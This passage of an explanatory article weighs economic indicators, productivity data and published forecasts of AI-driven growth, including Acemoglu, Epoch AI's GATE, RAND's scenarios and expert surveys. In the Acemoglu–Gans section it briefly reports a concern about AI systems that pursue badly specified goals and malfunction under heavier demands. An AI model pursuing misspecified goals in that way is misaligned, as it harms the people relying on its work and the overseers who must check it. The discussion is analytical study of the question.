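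The lab added several indicators, including interest rates and energy use. The least familiar is the network-adjusted capital share, which is the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. Suppose a server costs 100 dollars. The manufacturer pays 30 to its workers, keeps 30 for the owners of its capital and spends 40 on parts, and the parts makers split their 40 equally between workers and owners. Owners of capital receive 50 of the 100 dollars, so the share is 50 per cent. If the share reached 100 per cent for some product, making it would require no paid human work at any stage, as in an economy where machines build machines.

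To decide whether a recent figure is unusual, the lab compares it with thousands of possible histories in which nothing special happened. (The exact number does not matter much.) The procedure has five steps:

1. It converts each share $s$ to $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which has no upper limit. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent then counts almost four times as much as a rise from 50 to 55.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to the years up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for the tendency of good or bad years to come in runs.
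3. It uses the fitted model to generate an artificial history, then fits the model again to that history. Repeating this many times shows how uncertain the trend is.
4. It simulates the years after 2019 as if the indicator had merely fluctuated around its 2010 trend level.
5. It compares the real average over the past year with the simulated ones. A value above 95 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, one between 80 and 95 per cent as mild, and one in the bottom 20 per cent as contradictory. Anything else is neutral.

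The ratings in the update of 1 July 2026 were:

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP and labour productivity; network-adjusted capital share in electronics, and the highest such share in any industry; growth in total energy use |
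| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". In an earlier version called the Takeoff Tracker, it had rated interest rates neutral, and the other eleven ratings were the same.

If all twelve indicators were just fluctuating around their 2010 levels, chance would produce about 0.6 strong ratings, 1.8 mild ones and 2.4 contradictory ones. The actual counts of two, four and none are clearly more positive. But the indicators overlap. Two of the six positive ones concern software, and a single boom in data centres could plausibly raise information equipment, electricity generation and interest rates together.

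Both strong ratings also come from trends that began long before generative AI. The fourth step compares recent figures with a level fixed in 2010, so an indicator that was already rising can get a strong rating by continuing to rise. The lab does this deliberately because it counts a persistent trend as evidence. This is a reasonable way to test whether the economy is becoming more dependent on capital, but it does not show that AI has sped anything up. All three measures of growth itself were neutral.

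### Productivity in 2026

Official figures released since July are stronger. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output grew at the same rate, while hours worked did not change.

An annual rate of 4.9 per cent means that output per hour rose by 1.2 per cent in three months. Quarterly changes are so small that ordinary errors matter a lot. The Bureau first estimated 3.6 per cent for the same quarter, and raised the figure mainly because later data increased its estimate of output.

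The previous year shows why a single quarter is weak evidence. The Productivity Institute reported that productivity also rose at a rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Growth then fell to 1.6 per cent in the fourth quarter and 0.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 on a preliminary estimate, according to Trading Economics' *US Labor Productivity Beats Forecasts in Q4*. It was 1.4 per cent in the second quarter (Newsroom America). Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.4 per cent.

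Productivity has grown by an average of 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 per cent since 1947. The slow years after the financial crisis seem to be over, but growth has only returned to about its post-war average. Part of the improvement came before companies could use generative AI.

Productivity rose by 5.0 per cent over the year in nonfinancial corporations but fell by 0.1 per cent in manufacturing, where it has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since late 2019. If machines were starting to build more machines, manufacturing would probably show rapid gains, so these figures are evidence that the industrial version of the scenario has not begun.

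Total factor productivity (TFP) growth has slowed. The table combines the *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series for labour productivity with the matching series for TFP, both from FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Growth over the year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 2.0% | −1.6% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
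| TFP | 3.9% | −1.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

In 2025, output grew by 2.6 per cent, capital by 2.7 per cent and labour input by 1.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Capital and labour together grew by 1.7 per cent, which left 0.8 per cent for TFP after rounding. Labour productivity rose much faster than TFP, mainly because workers had more equipment. An investment boom can raise labour productivity in this way even if the equipment is no better, so during the AI boom TFP is the better test of whether technology is speeding up growth. TFP growth halved between 2023 and 2025, while AI improved greatly. However, the annual figures for 2026 are not out yet, and TFP includes measurement errors.

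### Why a record-low labour share proves little

Workers received 52.7 per cent of business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported a share of 52.9 per cent for the second quarter, then a record low. These figures exclude farms and government, so they are not directly comparable with the figure of roughly 60 per cent for the whole economy.

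Labour's share falls when pay grows more slowly than productivity. Over the past year, hourly pay including benefits rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 per cent. This is the direction expected in the singularity scenario.

But labour's share of income began falling decades before generative AI. Nordhaus describes labour's share of American income as rising gradually from 1929 to 1980 and then falling. The rise in capital's share was already visible by 1990 and sped up after 2000. He also cites Karabarbounis and Neiman's finding that labour's share fell by about 5 percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012.

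Economists disagree about what caused the change. Some of it may come from housing or measurement problems, because "capital income" in such data means everything except pay. It includes mineral royalties, part of what the self-employed earn, and depreciation, which is the value equipment loses as it wears out.

Depreciation matters more as companies buy more AI hardware. Wachter and Wachter's calculation includes an extra 1,050 billion dollars of AI capital. If a quarter of it wears out each year, customers have to pay about 260 billion dollars a year to replace it. That is about 0.8 per cent of American GDP, enough to lower labour's share by roughly half a percentage point without making any owner richer.

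The long decline in labour's share has several possible causes, so it is weak evidence of AI's influence. A clear acceleration would be better evidence, especially in industries that use AI heavily. The drop of 0.2 points in the latest quarter is too small to count as an acceleration, and productivity jumped that quarter, which lowers labour's share until pay catches up.

### Whether national statistics could give any warning

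Critics of Nordhaus's approach argue that a singularity might not show up in national data until it had started. The figures, like the elasticity of substitution, could look ordinary until machines learned the last few tasks.

The faster growth accelerates, the less warning the data give. In the square-root economy described earlier, growth reaches 4 per cent in year 50 and 20 per cent in year 90, so anyone who noticed that growth had doubled would have 40 years to prepare. If growth instead doubled every year, from 2 per cent to 4, 8, 16 and 32, people could dismiss the 4 per cent as one good year. The 8 per cent would be unmistakable, but by the time the full-year figures came out, growth would already be on its way to 16 per cent. It would pass Nordhaus's 20 per cent threshold about a year later.

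A modest acceleration is hard to confirm for a different reason. Suppose annual productivity growth typically strays 1.5 percentage points from its trend. An average over $n$ years then has an error of about

$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

An economist needs nine years of data to bring the error down to half a point, the most it can be for reasonable confidence that the trend has risen by one point. A jump of 10 points would be obvious within a year. Economists can therefore use national statistics to detect explosive growth soon after it starts, but would take years to detect the small changes that might come before it.

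Nordhaus's model may also be the wrong one to test. In his Overcoming Bias blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson points out that growth in the model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, and he argues that this is only one of many ways to model a singularity. If AI sped up research instead, TFP might accelerate well before the mix of capital changed, and four of the six tests could then fail in the years just before a singularity. Participants in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion also object that Nordhaus relies on fairly little data from a short period and makes strong assumptions about how technology would change.

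The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, argued in a report that 120 years of steady growth is not enough to rule out another rise, because growth has risen greatly over history and nobody fully understands why. This is a good reason not to treat the failed tests as proof that no singularity will happen.

The tests still have some use. One participant in the forum discussion argues that periods of fast acceleration tend to follow one another, and so do stagnant periods. By this reasoning, the past few decades of slow growth are a reason to expect a delay of perhaps 20 to 40 years compared with a simple extrapolation such as Roodman's.

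Physical construction should also give some warning. Even if software improved overnight, robots, chip factories and power stations would take time to build, and they would appear in investment and electricity figures before they produced much. The Stanford lab's indicators for information equipment and electricity generation are therefore more useful as warnings than its output indicators. But a wasteful building boom would also raise these warning indicators, so the lab mostly avoids leading indicators and concentrates on measures where a transformation should eventually become visible. This makes its tracker better suited to confirming that a transformation has begun than to predicting one.

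### The productivity J-curve

A second objection is that AI may already be producing large gains that GDP does not record. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argues that major technologies follow a "J-curve", in which measured productivity dips or stagnates and then climbs steeply. Companies must retrain staff, reorganise work and build new systems before they benefit from a new technology. National accounts include the cost of these changes but omit much of the value they create.

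A hypothetical company has 100 workers who produce 100 units of output a year. It assigns 5 of them to redesign its processes around AI. Measured output falls to 95, so productivity seems to drop by 5 per cent, although those 5 workers are producing something valuable. Three years later they return to their old jobs, and the new processes raise output to 110. Measured productivity rises by 16 per cent, from 95 to 110, but the real improvement is 10 per cent. Productivity statistics understate progress during the investment phase and overstate it afterwards.

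In February 2026 Brynjolfsson said that the American economy was moving into the later, "harvest" phase. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports Brynjolfsson's estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average for the previous decade. Revised figures had just cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP appeared to be growing quickly, suggesting that each worker was producing more than previously thought.

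The official figures turned out lower. Productivity grew by 2.1 per cent in 2025, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026), or 2.2 per cent in the slightly different series in the table above. When Brynjolfsson wrote, forecasters expected fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7 per cent, but business output grew by only 1.5 per cent. The revision of about 400,000 jobs was roughly a quarter of one per cent of American employment, so it could add only about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth.

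Brynjolfsson warned that confirming a new trend would take several more periods of strong growth. His own lab still rated productivity growth neutral in July. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said at the time of the announcement that AI was visible everywhere except in the economic data. He left open whether a J-curve explained this. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics was more positive, because output in information and communications had kept rising while employment there fell. That is fair evidence of higher productivity in that sector, but the sector is too small to raise national growth much by itself.

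The J-curve could easily hide a modest acceleration, but it could not hide explosive growth for long. Suppose true output had grown by 10 per cent a year for three years while measured output grew by 2.5 per cent a year. In the third year, the statistics would miss about a fifth of everything the economy produced. Companies would have to be devoting a fifth of the country's resources to retraining, reorganisation and other uncounted work, and people would surely notice the resulting shortages of everything else.

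### Free and fast-improving products

GDP also has trouble with products that are free or that improve quickly. Statisticians calculate the growth of real output by taking the growth of spending and subtracting the growth of prices:

$$g_{\text{real output}} = g_{\text{spending}} - g_{\text{prices}}$$

If an AI subscription costs 20 dollars a month and becomes twice as useful at the same price, its real price has halved. Statisticians who record an unchanged price will miss the improvement. Nordhaus gives phone cameras as an earlier example. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about 20 dollars to make but took pictures as good as those from a separate camera costing 100 to 200 dollars. As of 2016, the Bureau of Labor Statistics made no explicit adjustment for better phones.

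Most gains from business software reach GDP because they raise the output of the companies that use it. Businesses bought 77 per cent of the information technology sold in America in 2002, and consumers' purchases of it were only about 2.5 per cent of GDP. Nordhaus supposes that official figures understate productivity growth in these consumer products by 10 percentage points a year, which he considers an upper limit. He puts the effect on the whole economy at 0.025 per cent a year, but this looks like a slip, since 10 per cent of 2.5 per cent is 0.25 per cent. An extra quarter of a point would be a noticeable addition to TFP growth of about 1 per cent a year, but it would still leave growth far below any singularity threshold.

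Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI's missing contribution is similar. It implies that GDP missed about 115 billion dollars of AI's value between 2022 and 2025, or a little over a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year. Free chatbots might add more. If 150 million Americans each got 50 dollars' worth of uncounted benefit a month, the total would be 90 billion dollars a year, about 0.3 per cent of GDP. But that would raise the level of welfare once, and would add to growth only while the total was rising.

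The Stanford lab plans to add its GDP-B measure to the tracker. GDP-B tries to value the benefits people get from goods, including free ones, instead of what they pay. It could show that people are gaining more from AI than the official figures suggest, particularly in health and education, where output is hard to measure. It is less likely to show an industrial explosion that the official figures missed, because such an explosion would consist largely of robots, power stations and factories that companies buy at recorded prices.

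## Who forecasts explosive growth, and on what grounds

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). If the American economy would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, then after ten years it would be 1 per cent larger than without AI's contribution under the lowest forecast, and 13 times as large under the highest.

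Lists of explosive growth forecasts mix several kinds of evidence. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they are true. For example, Korinek and Suh's 18 per cent growth rate often appears in these lists, but it comes from a scenario that assumes machines will be able to do all work within 20 years. A survey shows what a group of people believe and how much they disagree. Their beliefs are a weaker guide to the future here than usual, because nobody has a track record of forecasting the effects of AGI.

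One person's judgement can draw on information that no model includes, such as experience with an unreleased AI system, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind it. Company statements are good evidence of what a company plans and what it wants investors to believe, but weak evidence about national growth, which depends on millions of other firms.

### Growth of 10 per cent a year and more

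The best-known high forecasts are personal judgements. Amodei says that AI could push growth to roughly 10 to 15 per cent a year, which would double output every five to seven years. He does not expect his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to raise output in proportion to its size, because experiments take time and institutions change slowly.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". In his account, AI takes over AI research and makes ten years of progress in algorithms in a year or less. This produces a superintelligence that solves robotics, and robots then build more factories and more robots. The timing therefore depends on both AI research and robotics. If robots aren't good enough to do this work until 2040, growth of 30 per cent a year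 in the early 2030s is very unlikely, even if AI research speeds up as he expects.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told readers of a widely shared post to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the post. Moll and Imas, who collected these three statements, take Douglas to mean growth of 100 per cent a year. But his wording could also mean two doublings over the decade, which would require growth of only 15 per cent a year, close to Amodei's figure, or three, which would require 23 per cent.

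All these forecasters have an interest in being believed. Amodei runs an AI company and Douglas works for it, Musk owns a competitor, and Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that bets on AI. Forecasts of enormous growth help raise money for data centres. However, Amodei has also suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years, which is hard to explain purely as an attempt to win customers.

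Financial interests do not all favour high forecasts. Moll has bet money on slow growth. Charles Jones, whose weak-link argument sceptics rely on heavily, became a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026. According to the biographical note in Jones's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of the article on weak links, the company first approached him when the article was in proofs.

Moll and Imas suggest that people who expect explosive growth may be extrapolating from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. That is plausible for programmers, whose work AI has already transformed. Moll and Imas also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth theory. But explaining why people might hold a belief does not show that it is false. One could explain economists' caution the same way, since they have spent their careers studying an economy that grows by 2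 per cent a year.

### What drives Epoch AI's 30 per cent

The highest growth forecast from a formal model comes from GATE, which Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025. Its default settings produce world economic growth of 30 per cent a year by 2035. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises this forecast and 13 others.

GATE uses the loop described earlier, in which AI raises output and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Every 9 to 16 months, better algorithms also halve the computing needed to train a given system.

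GATE's most questionable assumption is that a single planner, who knows how the model works, decides on the spending and invests whatever gives the average household the best life over time. In 2025 this planner would have put about 25 trillion dollars into AI, more than a fifth of world output. The five largest American builders of data centres spent 381 billion dollars that year, about one sixty-fifth as much. Real investors do not know whether AI will be able to do all work, and suppliers cannot deliver enough chips for spending on that scale. GATE is therefore more useful for showing how much investment would be worthwhile if its account of AI progress were right than for predicting when explosive growth would start.

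The results also depend heavily on the settings. Cunningham quotes both the result mentioned earlier, growth above 20 per cent with only 30 per cent of tasks automated, and another of 12 per cent growth with 40 per cent automated. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to automate the hardest work.

Erdil does not treat the default result as his own forecast. Cunningham quotes him as saying "i don't personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth" in America over the next ten years. Erdil expects such growth later. He has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so he also has a commercial interest in automation.

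### How Acemoglu gets less than 1 per cent

Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.7 per cent over ten years comes from a short multiplication:

$$\Delta \text{TFP} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{cost saved on each}$$

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 why this works for small changes. If a task accounts for 2 per cent of all spending and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the economy saves 0.2 per cent.

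Acemoglu took from other research that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks in America, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI saves about 27 per cent of the labour cost of a task. Labour is only part of the total cost, so if it makes up 57 per cent, the saving on the whole task is about 15 per cent:

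$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.0071$$

Acemoglu then lowered the result to 0.53 per cent because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, and AI would probably save less on work where the right answer depends on context. He said of the gain, "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years."

Acemoglu's pessimistic result depends more on his inputs than on his formula. Doubling the first three inputs raises the total eightfold, to 5.7 per cent, or a little over half a point a year. His inputs describe AI as it was around 2023. The 20 per cent comes from ratings of what that year's language models could do, and the 23 per cent from a study of computer vision. If people now use Claude for a quarter of the tasks in half of all jobs, as McCrory reported, AI already plays some part in roughly an eighth of tasks. That is well above the 4.6 per cent Acemoglu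 gets by multiplying those two figures, although using AI on a task doesn't necessarily save money.

The formula also leaves out new products and AI's effect on research. Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable estimate of how the first chatbots would affect existing work. It is almost no use for predicting the effects of AGI, because a formula for small changes stops working when AI can do most tasks.

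In October 2026 Acemoglu posted seven questions about AI. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) reprints them with replies by the economist Joshua Gans. Acemoglu accepted that current models are impressively capable and that AI could be transformative. But he suspected that, instead of superintelligence, AI companies were creating "distorted intelligence", systems that pursue badly specified goals and malfunction more often as people ask more of them. Gans replied that a system could be both superintelligent and distorted.

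Acemoglu was mainly discussing safety and regulation, but his worry also matters for growth because people have to check an unreliable system's work. This reduces the savings on each task and the number of tasks worth automating. He also wants to confine AI to safe uses, but Gans objects that this would slow the experiments through which people discover what AI is good for.

### Many low forecasts from one formula

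Cunningham's compilation shows how far apart the forecasts are, and also how much they have in common.

| Forecast | Added to yearly growth | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points | Tasks affected times cost saved |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 | The same approach, with savings rising to 40% |
| IMF, Europe, 2025 | 0.2 | Acemoglu's framework over five years |
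| European Central Bank, 2025 | 0.29 | Acemoglu's framework, adjusted for the euro area |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | A model of many industries, with savings of 30% |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68–1.3 | Acemoglu's formula with other inputs, and comparison with earlier technologies |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | Ratings of which work activities AI can do |
| Bank for International Settlements, 2024 | 2.5 | An assumed productivity gain of 1.5 points, plus its wider effects |
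| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | Cognitive workers 30% more productive, plus faster innovation |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18% growth in total | Machines able to do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 30% growth in total | GATE's default settings |

At least five of these forecasts use Acemoglu's method or something close to it, and the IMF and Penn Wharton both reuse his 23 per cent. The Bank for International Settlements took its 1.5 points partly from Goldman Sachs. The agreement between forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. They could all be wrong for the same reason, because they all estimate what AI will do to the tasks people perform now.

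Estimates differ widely even within this group. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but read the studies behind each input differently. They got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

Asterisk describes a chart in which Cunningham separates "AI insiders" from "economists and institutionalists". Nearly all the economists expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points a year to growth, while insiders expect as much as 30. The split is less clean in the table, because Korinek and Suh are economists and got 18 per cent. They considered what happens if AI can do everything, which most of the other economists did not.

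### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND Corporation, falls between the two groups. It compares two imaginary futures. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can do any worker's or researcher's job and can be copied. Sytsma ran a growth model for 2025 to 2045 many times, drawing values for uncertain quantities at random from plausible ranges.

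Tool World grew only about 0.2 percentage points a year faster than it would have without AI, close to Acemoglu's result. Agent World grew by 4 to 6 per cent a year on average, 3.8 points faster than Tool World, and by 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times as large.

A few extreme runs pull these averages up. An extra 3.8 points of growth a year for 20 years would make an economy only about twice as large, but Agent World's economy ends up 3.6 times as large on average because some runs put it several orders of magnitude ahead. The median difference in growth is 2.6 points a year, which compounds to an economy about 1.7 times as large. The typical run is therefore a strong boom, though growth is explosive in some runs.

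The two quantities that matter most are how much computing one AI worker needs and what share of income the economy invests in computing. If AI agents make up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World. With fewer agents in research, the gains are much smaller, which fits the weak-link models.

Sytsma's assumptions make it unsurprising that Agent World usually wins. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the number of workers in Tool World grows only with the population. Sytsma also assumes that Agent World has no accidents, no costly transition and no AI that pursues the wrong goals. The simulations are more useful for estimating how large the benefits of delaying agents would need to be to justify the delay. Sytsma calculates that giving up agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought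 safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of current GDP.

### The same questions put to both groups

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a survey to test whether economists and AI experts would disagree about the same future, which models built on different assumptions cannot show. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

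Participants forecast American growth based on their own expectations, then under each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid AI progress). In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenario specifies AI's capabilities but not how widely firms use it.

| Median forecast of yearly growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
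|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–29, own expectations | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–49, own expectations | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–49, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Even when told to assume rapid progress, the median AI expert expects at most about half the growth that Amodei does, so the famous forecasts are evidently not typical of people who work on AI. But the medians don't reflect the long tail of higher forecasts. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 per cent when they pooled the answers, and more than a few AI experts gave substantial weight to growth at or above that cap.

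The sample is also small and probably unrepresentative. Only about 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Just 27 of the AI experts in the final sample worked in the industry. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had earlier argued that explosive growth was a serious possibility, so its funding does not obviously explain the low forecasts.

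Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance. If it happened, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent by 2050, with AI eliminating about 10 million jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of all wealth, up from 71 per cent. Even with these changes, the economy in their forecast would grow no faster than it did at times in the twentieth century.

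*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study, reports that economists explain this mostly by slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Others mention ageing, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. Some doubt that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

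China's long boom is the usual counterexample, and the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) compares it with the 15.4 per cent growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario. The comparison makes the scenario look more plausible than it is, because China averaged about 10 per cent in its fastest decades and could copy technology that richer countries had already invented.

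### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

Cunningham argued that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and differ on whether AI will become that capable. Karger and colleagues tested this by separating their survey respondents' disagreement about how likely each AI scenario was from their disagreement about what would happen in each. Most of the disagreement about the long run was over the economic effects of each scenario. Economists and AI experts also disagreed more within their own groups than with each other.

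This is good evidence against Cunningham's explanation, but the scenarios fix only what AI can do in 2030, while the growth forecasts run to 2050. Of two people who both assume rapid progress until 2030, one may expect AI to then stall just short of full automation, while the other may expect full automation by 2035. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI after 2030.

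Cunningham finds the survey answers puzzling. People have told him that their forecasts are moderate because very capable AI could raise GDP or wreck it. If so, their pessimistic forecasts should be lower under rapid progress, since a disaster would be more likely, but they are higher. Economists' pooled answers for 2030 give a 10 per cent chance of growth below 1.2 per cent under rapid progress, and below 0.7 per cent on their own expectations. Fear of disaster therefore does not explain their moderation, at least not up to 2030. Slow adoption and bottlenecks fit the answers better.

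### Why argument has changed so few minds

In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster started at 5 per cent and the median AI expert at 25 per cent. The organisers shared everyone's arguments and offered rewards for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 per cent, while the experts' median was still 25 per cent.

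In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, two people who knew each other's arguments well were similarly far apart. Tamay Besiroglu, later one of GATE's creators, gave a 65 per cent chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, while Matt Clancy gave 10 to 20 per cent. In an August 2026 Asterisk essay, a sceptic who took part in a similar debate reports that people are still exchanging the same arguments about bottlenecks, adoption and the limits of intelligence.

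In the essay's account, the disagreement comes from starting beliefs, which reflect a lifetime of evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI. These beliefs can keep two reasonable people apart even when they see the same new evidence. Suppose a superforecaster puts the probability of explosive growth at 2.5 per cent and an AI expert puts it at 25 per cent, and both see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming. By Bayes' rule, the superforecaster should move to about 5 per cent and the expert to 40. Both have responded correctly, yet the gap between them has widened from 22.5 points to about 35. Moving the superforecaster to 50 per cent would take evidence 39 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not.

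No growth model can supply evidence that strong, because a model can usually produce either ordinary growth or an explosion. Jones and Tonetti's simulations, for instance, produce both, depending on how fast automation proceeds. A reader who already finds one outcome more plausible therefore has little reason to change their mind.

### Changes of mind in 2026

Evidence about AI itself has persuaded some people more than argument has. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics and other work with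 checkable answers, and another was METR's findings at Anthropic.

This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and turning it into a growth forecast requires the further steps that economists dispute. Patel (2026) accepts part of the economists' case in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a reply to critics. Patel says a system like GPT-6 cannot automate all white-collar work, because current models still lack basic learning abilities. The new forecast depends on AI researchers removing that weakness, and therefore on the research loop.

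Erdil is somewhat more cautious. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he sees an even chance that it comes sooner. Even this slower forecast is much faster than the economists' low estimates.

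Some economists have also shifted their views. In July 2026 a group of them released "We Must Act Now", a statement that Fortune (2026) describes as an admission that the profession is flying blind on AI. It warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Because the statement says only "may" and "could", an economist who gives rapid progress a 14 per cent chance could sign it without changing any forecast. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 per cent is stronger evidence of a shift. They offer it as an argument against explosive growth, yet it is about as high as the most optimistic of the economists' estimates in Cunningham's table, apart from Korinek and Suh's scenario.

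Some of the new predictions will be testable soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The robot prediction is the more informative test for growth, because most economists expect physical work to be automated slowly.
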